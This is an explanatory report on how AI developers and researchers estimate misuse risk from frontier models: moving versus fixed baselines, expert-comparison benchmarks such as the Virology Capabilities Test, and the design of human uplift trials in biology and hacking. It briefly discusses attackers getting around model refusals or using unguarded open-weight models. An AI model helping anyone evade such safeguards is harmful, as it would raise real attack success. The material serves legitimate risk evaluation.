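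Developers gradually added comparisons with rivals to these frameworks. As Williams and colleagues recount, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provisions in their first frameworks but added them in 2025.

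Anthropic's current policy goes further by separating what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that its previous policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That isn't quite accurate, because the May 2025 version contained the exception for rivals that Williams and colleagues quote. The new policy builds that exception into its basic structure.

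Regulation hasn't settled which comparison to use. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open models when assessing security risks. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks.

### When is it true that "others already offer this"?

A company might argue that it can relax its safeguards because attackers could use a rival's equally capable model instead. Williams and colleagues break this argument into three claims: the rival's model has the dangerous capability, its safeguards are weaker, and relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

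The first claim is hard to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows even less about a rival's model, and the rival's publicity may exaggerate what the model can do. The second claim is hard to establish because companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model. A company also saves money if it decides that its rival is more reckless, so commercial pressure encourages mistakes in that direction.

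The third claim depends on how attackers behave. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

- Attackers know that the rival's model would help them. The authors think this is questionable, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public.
- Attackers can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but an open-weight model may require computing power or technical skill that an attacker lacks.
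- Attackers gain nothing from using both models together. The authors consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

An invented example shows what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt. Forty of them know about a poorly protected rival model and have a 14% chance of success with it. The other 60 use a better-known model whose safeguards keep them at the pre-AI rate of 5%. On average, 8.6 attacks succeed. The maker of the better-known model then drops its safeguards, reasoning that its model is no more capable than the rival's. Now all 100 attackers have a 14% chance, and the average rises to 14 successful attacks. If the 40 who know about the rival can reach 18% by combining the two models, the average is 15.6.

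The uplift over the rival's model was zero, yet the decision added at least 5.4 successful attacks. The company used the best tool available to attackers as its baseline, but it needed to know which tools they were actually using. A post-AI baseline that assumes every attacker already uses the most dangerous model available tends to understate the effect of a release. Researchers could in principle correct this by estimating how many attackers use each tool, but that mix is also unknown.

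The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives some of its users dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use such models, whether or not a rival model has the same fault.

### Who is responsible for the total?

The case for a moving baseline is that it measures what a company can change. Suppose models 1 to 4 are already on the market and a company decides not to release model 5. Attackers then succeed 17% of the time instead of 20%, so the decision prevents 3 points of uplift. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, model 5's uplift would be 15 points, but 12 of those would remain whatever the company did.

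The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The Forum also notes that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, which a baseline fixed in 2023 would miss.

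But a moving baseline also leaves out the contribution of a company's own earlier models. The maker of model 5 also made model 3, so its two releases together raised the success rate by 6 points. Once model 3 is on the market, it becomes part of the baseline for model 5, and its 3 points no longer count against anyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised the question in 2024 of whether a baseline that includes current AI should contain the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

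A natural answer is to report both overall and marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which the company promises every three to six months, do roughly this. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant overall risk, even if they add little to what other developers' models already contribute. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

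Reporting both the total increase since the pre-AI baseline (say, 15 points) and the part that came from the latest release (say, 3 points) largely settles the measurement question. But someone still has to decide who should act on the total when each developer can say that its own release added only a small part of it.

The problem is sharpest when two companies are about to release equally capable models. Suppose either model alone would raise the success rate from 17% to 20%, and both together would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference, because the other's will have the same effect. Yet if both held back, the rate would stay at 17%. Under Meta's 2025 wording, a model crosses the critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so neither model would cross it, however bad the scenario was.

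Courts have faced similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face the same reasoning, especially if they weakened safeguards they already had because a competitor's were weaker. Such a company could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

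*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if rivals' future models count as part of the baseline, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. To prevent such a race, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, and to publicly acknowledge any change. These rules still leave room for a large drop in protection. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50% of attacks, a company whose own stopped 95% could drop to 55% and still be more protective (invented figures). Preventing such a drop therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's further condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and checking that condition involves all the difficulties of judging a rival's model.

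Limiting the total probably requires someone with authority over every developer. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds based on expected harm and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. Its risk model for cyberattacks uses data from real incidents, but the paper finds the evidence for biology too thin to support a numerical floor.

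Until such an authority exists, the most defensible approach is to use a fixed baseline to decide when a model needs serious scrutiny and a moving baseline to estimate what a particular release would change. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. If a company reports only the estimate from the moving baseline, nobody can tell from it when the combined risk has become unacceptable.

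### Open weights

A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So for a company deciding about its own closed model, the best open-weight model is a more reliable baseline than a rival's closed model. In the invented example, if every developer withdrew its closed models, attackers could still reach 8% with model 1, rather than the original 5%.

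For the same reason, a post-AI baseline is dangerous for decisions about releasing open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but argues that developers must not justify each open release by its small difference from the last, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A regulator who notices too late that small steps have added up to a large increase in risk can still reverse some of them if the models are closed, but not if the weights are public.

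An open-weight release can remove the option of reducing harm by withdrawing models, even if it adds no uplift today. Suppose attackers succeed 17% of the time with model 4, which is closed, and another developer releases an equally capable model with open weights. The release adds no uplift over the best model already available. But before the release, withdrawing the closed models would have reduced the success rate to 8%. Afterwards it would stay at 17%, so the release makes 9 percentage points of uplift permanent. A developer considering an open release should therefore compare its model both with what attackers have now and with what they would still have if every closed model were withdrawn.

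## What does it show when a model outscores human experts on a test?

AI companies often publish a cheaper comparison than any of these, in which a model and a group of human experts answer the same questions. The experts' average serves as a human reference score. How strongly a higher model score suggests danger depends on who the experts were and how they worked.

The best-known case in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the non-profit SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory experiment with viruses, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

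### How the experts came to score 22%

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the test. It recruited virologists by email and at a virology conference, requiring at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six). Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

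About three dozen experts then took parts of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio gave each expert questions in their claimed areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They averaged 22.1%.

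That is a low score for specialists working in their own fields, and the marking probably explains much of it. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. She would get credit for a question with seven statements 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Someone who made half as many errors, judging 90% of statements correctly, would get credit 48% of the time, more than twice as often.

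The questions are also unusually hard. SecureBio chose problems that virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance, so the experts' 22% score doesn't measure how often virologists get their daily work right. The answer key is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus, while models are good at it because they have learned from many experts' writing. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of the experts' "errors" may likewise be reasonable disagreements.

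Working conditions matter too. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls taking failed experiments to several colleagues while doing a PhD, but the test forbids asking colleagues for help. Pay can also change the result, because an expert paid a flat fee per question does best by answering quickly, while a bonus for correct answers would reward using the full half hour.

### What it means to beat 94% of experts

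SecureBio reported that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists. To get the second figure, SecureBio compared each expert with the model on only the questions that expert had answered, because the experts answered different questions and some sets may have been harder than others. If there were exactly 36 experts, the model beat 34 of them.

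If those 36 were a random sample of virologists, a 95% confidence interval for the share would be about 81% to 99%. The real uncertainty is larger, because people who agree to take a difficult test for an AI evaluation are not a random sample.

An expert's score can also be based on very few questions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on another of its benchmarks, World Class Biology, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Scores based on so few questions can distort the experts' average. Suppose one expert gets both of her questions right and another gets 4 out of 20. Averaging their two scores gives 60%, but pooling their answers gives 6 out of 22, or 27%.

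Later models have outscored the experts by wider margins. The table shows SecureBio's own measurements on the VCT, the last of which comes from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
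| GPT-5.6 Sol (released June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |

Hindustan Times gave a higher range in May 2026, 55% to 61% for the latest models, which it likened to the performance of teams of top virologists. SecureBio's best result on the full test a month earlier was 52%, so the newspaper's figures may come from a different set of questions or a different answer format. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models score higher on ordinary multiple choice than when they must select every correct statement.

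Open-weight models have also outscored the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's model, Beam, scored 52%. The experts' average on the text-only questions was 21.1%.

### A different panel can reverse the result

Suppose generalists score 20% on some test and specialists score 40% (invented figures). A panel with 80% generalists averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24%. A panel with 20% generalists averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36%. A model that scores 30% is therefore 6 points above the expert average on the first panel and 6 points below it on the second.

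If g is the generalists' share of the panel, the average score is 40 − 20g, so the model beats the average whenever generalists make up more than half of the panel. The share of experts the model outscores also depends on the panel's mix. If everyone scores exactly their group's average, the model beats 80% of the first panel and 20% of the second.

Matching questions to specialities, as SecureBio did, should push each expert's score towards the specialist's 40%, which makes the panel harder to beat. This makes sense for testing whether a model could stand in for the specialist a laboratory would consult. But the average doesn't show how any one virologist would do on the whole test. Most would presumably do worse outside their own fields, so the model's advantage over a typical virologist across all 322 questions is probably larger than the published one. However, anyone who overstated their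 expertise would have lowered the specialists' average.

### What developers disclose about their experts

Readers can only judge what such a result shows if they know who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, asks developers to state how many people supplied the human score, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human score should explain why and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement of what a given score would mean.

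*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps. Three reports are too few to describe the industry, but the same problem appears in later work. Reflection's descriptions of its four biology knowledge tests do not state how many experts took any of them. The reference is a score above the experts' median for two tests and above their mean for a third. The median and mean can differ a lot. If five experts score 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 60%, their median is 10% and their mean is 20%, so a model that scores 15% beats the median but not the mean.

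Small panels of experts give unreliable averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), the average of 36 experts has a standard error of 2 points, while the average of five has a standard error of more than 5. But a larger panel would not correct a poor mix of generalists and specialists, so developers should also publish separate scores for each kind of expert.

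### Why a lead over experts is not uplift

In a benchmark, the model and the experts each answer alone, so nobody receives help. The invented example below shows how widely uplift can differ from the model's lead over experts.

| All figures invented | Model alone | Experts | Novices without model | Novices with model | Model's lead over experts | Uplift for novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
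| Strong model, used well | 50% | 22% | 5% | 45% | 28 points | 40 points |
| Strong model, used badly | 50% | 22% | 5% | 8% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Weak model, used well | 18% | 22% | 5% | 15% | −4 points | 10 points |

The strong model outscores experts by the same margin in both rows, but its uplift depends on how well novices use it. When novices use it badly, they gain less from it than from the weak model, which scores below the experts. Outscoring experts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift.

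A test removes much of the work that a user would have to do. The VCT gives the model a complete description of the problem and, as Cai notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, measures only a single exchange. A novice would have to get far enough into an experiment to encounter the problem, recognise it and describe it. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes considerable expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to that point. That is plausible, and novices with AI have since outscored the expert average on this test. But we can't tell from either the argument or the scores whether novices could carry out the advice at a laboratory bench.

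Epoch AI lists manual skills learned by doing and access to a well-equipped laboratory as two obstacles that written tests hardly measure. It thinks the skills obstacle is somewhat overrated, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above other barriers. Anthropic similarly distinguished knowledge from practice. It reported that Claude had gone from below the VCT's expert score to comfortably above it within a year, but that its models could not yet do science autonomously at an expert's level.

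A model also provides uplift only to people who choose to use it. After the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a language model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all of them said they did not currently use language models in their work. The models therefore gave those virologists no uplift at the time, though they might have if the virologists had used them.

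These gaps help explain why Paskov and colleagues' review of the field describes benchmarks used alone as poor predictors of real-world effects. Benchmarks can understate those effects as well as overstate them, because a single exchange may not show how much help someone could get by asking follow-up questions for weeks.

### What a test score can establish

Epoch AI argues that a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little biological risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous". A model that can't explain how to fix an experiment can't teach a novice to do it, but a correct explanation may or may not be enough for the novice to succeed.

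A score below the experts' is not enough to rule out uplift. The weak model in the table scores below them but still gives novices 10 points of uplift, because it can supply much that they don't know. The model's score should be compared with what the target population could score using its ordinary tools. Even a model that scores no higher than its users might help by supplying information they lack, so the case for ruling out uplift is strongest when the model's score is close to what guessing would achieve.

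A score can also understate what a model knows if the model didn't try to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar benchmark about especially dangerous pathogens. If refusals count as wrong answers, the resulting very low score reflects the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. Someone who found a way around the safeguards might get far more help than the score suggests. Leaving out the refused questions gives a better idea of what the model knows, but the remaining questions may be easier than the ones it refused.

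Benchmarks are also good for comparing models, because researchers can easily give the same questions to dozens of them. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight benchmarks. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and April 2025. Measuring uplift in a trial would have required a new group of participants for each model.

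Such comparisons can inform a decision that uses a post-AI baseline. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", which under its safety framework means that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored 52% on the VCT, level with an existing open model and below two others, which supports that rating. But equal scores imply equal uplift only if people can get equally useful help from both models, which a benchmark doesn't test.

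Small differences in score also mean little. With about 100 questions and scores near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, though comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Beam came first of 13 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but only 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2, and it came eighth on a test of general molecular biology. A ranking should therefore cover several tests and treat close scores as ties.

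Expert scores become less useful for ranking models as the models improve. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the human-pathogen test, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on the VCT, so "better than experts" no longer distinguishes between them. The test can still distinguish between them, because even the best models miss many questions. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, because Claude had passed the expert score. Epoch AI replied that the test could still separate them. The highest score by any model at the time was 43.8%.

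## How do recruitment and design decide whom a trial describes?

To find out whether novices can use a model's knowledge, researchers have to give the model to some novices and not to others. Each step of such a trial, from the advertisement to the treatment of dropouts, affects whose uplift it measures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people in Massachusetts attempted a series of biology tasks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

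### Eligibility, recruitment and pre-tests

A trial's eligibility rules determine who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. They set no limit on academic knowledge, and half of the participants came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. Participants also had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for most of the summer. That schedule suits students better than people with full-time jobs, and 81% of the participants were undergraduates.

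Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, while 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did coding tasks. Because the two groups did different tasks, a difference in uplift between them could come from the tasks rather than the people.

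Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Some researchers preferred to select participants more carefully, because similar people give less variable results and selected participants drop out less often. This makes the results more precise, but they describe a narrower population.

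One interviewee suggested avoiding recruitment by studying staggered product launches. If a company gives different regions access to a model in an order unrelated to users' skill, researchers can compare the early regions with the late ones. The comparison would describe ordinary customers rather than attackers, and researchers would rarely see whether an attack had succeeded.

A pre-test can show how skilled the volunteers are. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* compared two ways of choosing people for a hacking experiment. People with a professional hacking certificate got further than those without one, and scores on a skills test correlated moderately with progress (0.344). Admitting only certificate holders would be quick but would exclude capable self-taught hackers, and some real attackers are presumably like them. The study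 therefore recommends using both methods. A correlation of 0.344 means the test accounts for only about 12% of the variation in people's ranking, so two people with the same score may differ greatly in ability.

Researchers should also test participants' AI literacy. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Competence in using AI predicted how much people gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. If the same is true of misuse, two trials with equally inexperienced novices could find very different uplift because one recruited better AI users.

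### Assignment and training

Random assignment makes two groups similar on average, but in a small trial they can still differ by chance. Suppose researchers randomly divide 40 trained people and 40 novices into two groups of 40. About a quarter of the time, one group will get at least 23 of the trained people. If trained people succeed 40% of the time and novices 2% (invented figures), a 23–17 split creates a gap of almost 6 percentage points between the groups' success rates even if AI has no effect.

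Researchers can prevent this by randomising separately within each skill group, so that each condition gets 20 trained people and 20 novices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing so for both expertise and AI literacy. Hong and colleagues instead randomised separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, because they needed enough laboratory space for each. Their groups were still well balanced.

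Before assignment, all 153 participants received four hours of general training in using AI. Because everyone was trained, any difference between the groups comes from access to the models rather than from the training, and the trial describes people with at least that much preparation. Even after the training, some participants in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering AI to people, many of whom didn't use all of its features.

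Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more proficient novices might have gained more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying such factors, for example by giving some participants more training, better software around the model or repeated practice. A trial could train one group briefly, to approximate today's typical novice, and another for several weeks, to approximate a determined novice who takes the time to learn.

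### Access rules and leaks

Access rules determine what the control group can do without AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI-written search answers on the control group's devices and network. They also barred participants from getting help from other people or studying the tasks at home, so the result describes people working without helpers. An attacker with a knowledgeable friend would be more likely to succeed without AI and might gain less from it.

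Control participants may use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% succeed with it, but a quarter of the control group uses it. If those who use it are typical participants, the control group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 17 = 8%, and the measured uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 9.

If researchers know how many people cheated, they can divide the measured uplift by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used AI, which here gives 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 points. This correction assumes that group assignment affects success only through AI use. It estimates uplift for people who use AI only when the trial gives it to them, so it leaves out the cheats, who may be the keenest and most skilled users.

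In Hong and colleagues' study, four of the 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But people may not admit to cheating. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, issuing restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can confess without losing pay. They also suggested keeping the groups apart, because AI advice can spread through conversation. These measures are harder to maintain in a long, realistic study than in a short laboratory session.

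The AI can change during a trial too. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Their result therefore describes access to the leading models over one summer. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. If participants had started on different dates, they would have received different treatments.

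Researchers don't always know that a model has changed. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name was the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Readers would then know which model a result applies to, though that model may be out of date by publication.

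### Tasks, scoring and dropouts

Misuse trials use stand-in tasks because researchers can't ask people to carry out an attack. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. Interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would let research teams cover more routes without each designing everything from scratch.

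Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity and the expertise required, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their example of a minimum acceptable correlation is 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. Researchers can't check the prediction for the dangerous task itself, so the method can make a stand-in task more credible without fully validating it.

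Judges who know which participants had AI may score their work differently. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two couriers collected and shuffled the samples before other staff assessed them. For written work, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and checking that different judges agree. Judges might still recognize an AI-written answer by its style.

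Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. During Hong and colleagues' trial, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. If people in a control group give up sooner for this reason, the trial overstates how much AI adds for someone who never expected to have it.

Researchers also have to decide what to do about dropouts. In the invented example below, AI keeps some of the weaker participants from giving up:

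| All figures invented | Started | Dropped out | Succeeded | Success among those who stayed | Success among all who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 30 | 21 | 30% | 21% |
| With AI | 100 | 10 | 27 | 30% | 27% |

Leaving out the dropouts gives an uplift of zero, because the people who stayed in the two groups are no longer comparable. Counting everyone who started gives an uplift of 6 points. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using this second approach, known as intention-to-treat analysis, for the main result.

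Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as non-completers, and also reported results for the 128 who stayed. Those who stayed may be more like persistent attackers, but random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between the trial's groups once the others are excluded.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

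n = (zₐ + z_b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of zₐ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5% (zₐ = 1.96). The value of z_b depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, usually 80% (z_b = 0.84). With these values, a trial needs about 430 people per group to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one (7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025).

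A trial of the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, split into two groups of 55, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate from 5% to about 23% or more. Some earlier studies were much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list two by Anthropic with eight and ten people per condition, and several others with no published sample size. With ten people per group, if everyone without AI fails, at least five people with AI must succeed for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference. Graded scores can reveal smaller effects than a count of successes, but they measure quality or progress rather than whether people can finish the task.

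Guidance on these trials differs about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* wants a false-alarm risk of only 0.5% for new claims, because early mistakes could mislead a young field. For the same rise from 5% to 10%, these choices require:

| Risk of a false alarm | Power | People per group |
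|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 430 |
| 5% | 95% | 715 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 730 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 1,090 |

The two proposals cost about the same but protect against opposite mistakes. For a decision about releasing a model, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority seems right, because a stricter threshold without more participants would make a trial more likely to miss real uplift.

Both papers also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any uplift large enough to matter. If 5% of people succeed in each of two groups of 55, the estimated uplift is zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

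Power calculations also depend on guesses about how hard the tasks are. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence of tasks, so they needed about 75 people per group. Far fewer people completed it in both groups. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Larger pilot studies would help. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested trying out designs on AI agents first. This might reveal a badly designed task cheaply, but it can't show how often human novices will succeed.

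### Comparing two kinds of user takes more people

Finding out who gains most from AI requires a much larger trial than estimating the overall uplift. Suppose a trial has N people, half novices and half trained, and splits each group equally between AI and no AI. If individual outcomes have variance σ², the estimate of overall uplift has variance 4σ²/N. Each group has only N/2 people, so the estimate of its uplift has variance 8σ²/N. The difference between the two estimates has the sum of their variances, 16σ²/N, which is four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as the overall uplift therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall uplift.

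If 860 people (430 per group) are enough to detect an overall uplift of 5 points, about 3,440 are needed to detect a 5-point difference in uplift between novices and trained people, and about 13,800 to detect a 2.5-point difference.

An uneven mix raises the multiplier, from 4 to about 11 if only 10% of participants are trained. Researchers who want to compare the two kinds of user should therefore recruit equal numbers of each, even if one is rare among attackers. They should also publish each group's results, because the trial's overall average then describes an artificial population split evenly between the two.

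### Testing each person both ways

The trials described so far use a parallel-group design, in which each participant works either with AI or without it. In a crossover design, each participant does both, and researchers randomly choose who starts with AI. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes much of the noise from differences in ability.

If r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two rounds, a crossover trial needs about (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a parallel one. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs about 20 people where a parallel one needs 100. That makes crossover trials attractive for studying experts, who are scarce and expensive. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a crossover study of whether AI helps freelance software developers fix security flaws, aimed for 60 valid participants to detect a medium-sized effect. A parallel trial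 would usually need about twice as many.

The drawback of testing each person both with and without AI is that people learn from the first round. In an invented example, average scores are 40 without AI and 50 with it, and practice adds 10 points in the second round. People who start without AI score 40 and then 60, so AI appears to add 20 points. People who start with AI score 50 in both rounds, so it appears to add nothing. Averaging the two differences gives the correct answer of 10 points because the effects of practice cancel out.

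Practice gains in a crossover trial don't cancel if people learn more from working with AI. Suppose those who start with AI pick up a method that adds 16 points in the second round instead of 10. They score 50 with AI and then 56 without it, so AI appears to lower their scores by 6 points, and the average estimated benefit across both groups falls from 10 points to 7. Comparing only the first rounds removes this bias but gives up the main advantage of a crossover, which is comparing each person with themselves.

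Paired tasks can reduce how much learning people carry over from one experimental condition to the next. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, used them in a hacking experiment about attackers' cognitive weaknesses. The two versions of each task had similar aims but differed enough to limit the effect of learning, and two groups went through the conditions in opposite orders. New versions stop people from reusing an answer, but people can still reuse a method the AI taught them.

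A crossover is especially unsuitable for long trials with novices, because they may no longer be novices after eight weeks in a laboratory. It can also hide a real harm by counting skills learned from a model as part of unaided performance. An attacker who learned those skills would keep them after losing access to the model.

### How volunteers differ from determined attackers

The way a trial pays its participants affects how hard they work. *Helpful or Harmful?* pays developers a fixed amount regardless of their results, while Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. A determined attacker would probably work harder than participants paid in either way. The trial understates the attacker's uplift if this extra effort goes into getting better help from the AI, but overstates it if the effort would let the attacker succeed without AI.

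AI may also affect motivation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people on hacking tasks for the UK AI Security Institute. They suggest that AI helped novices partly by motivating them to continue past the first steps. Someone already determined to attack would gain less from that encouragement. Paying participants for success would make them more determined, but it would also tempt the control group to cheat, which would lower the measured uplift.

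How a time limit affects measured uplift depends on how long the task takes. Suppose a task takes 10 hours with AI and 30 without (invented figures). With a 20-hour limit, AI raises the success rate from 0% to 100%. The uplift is zero with a 40-hour limit, because everyone succeeds, and with a 5-hour limit, because nobody does. A limit can therefore overstate uplift for patient attackers if AI mainly saves time. It can understate uplift if neither group has time to finish the task or if people need weeks to learn to use the AI well.

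Refusals usually make a trial underestimate uplift for determined attackers. Half of the AI users in Aguirre and colleagues' trial met refusals, and 40% of those had to make at least three further attempts. An attacker who knew how to get around safeguards, or who used an open-weight model without them, would lose less time. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous exchanges. Their trial better describes people who have got past those filters, and may overstate uplift for users of the public products. Running a trial with and without safeguards would show how much they reduce uplift.

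Hong and colleagues also supplied an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. The trial missed some uplift if AI can help with that. But if an attacker can't get a laboratory even with AI, success at laboratory work may never matter. These biases run in different directions and nobody has measured their size, so researchers can't simply adjust a volunteer's uplift up or down to estimate an attacker's.

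### What researchers should report

Readers can judge these biases only if researchers describe their choices. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns.

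*Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 recommendations for good practice, drawing on standards for medical trials. It recommends that researchers register their plans in advance and name the population in the title. They should also report how many people they screened, enrolled, retained and analysed, and compare those people with the target population. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following these recommendations improves research.

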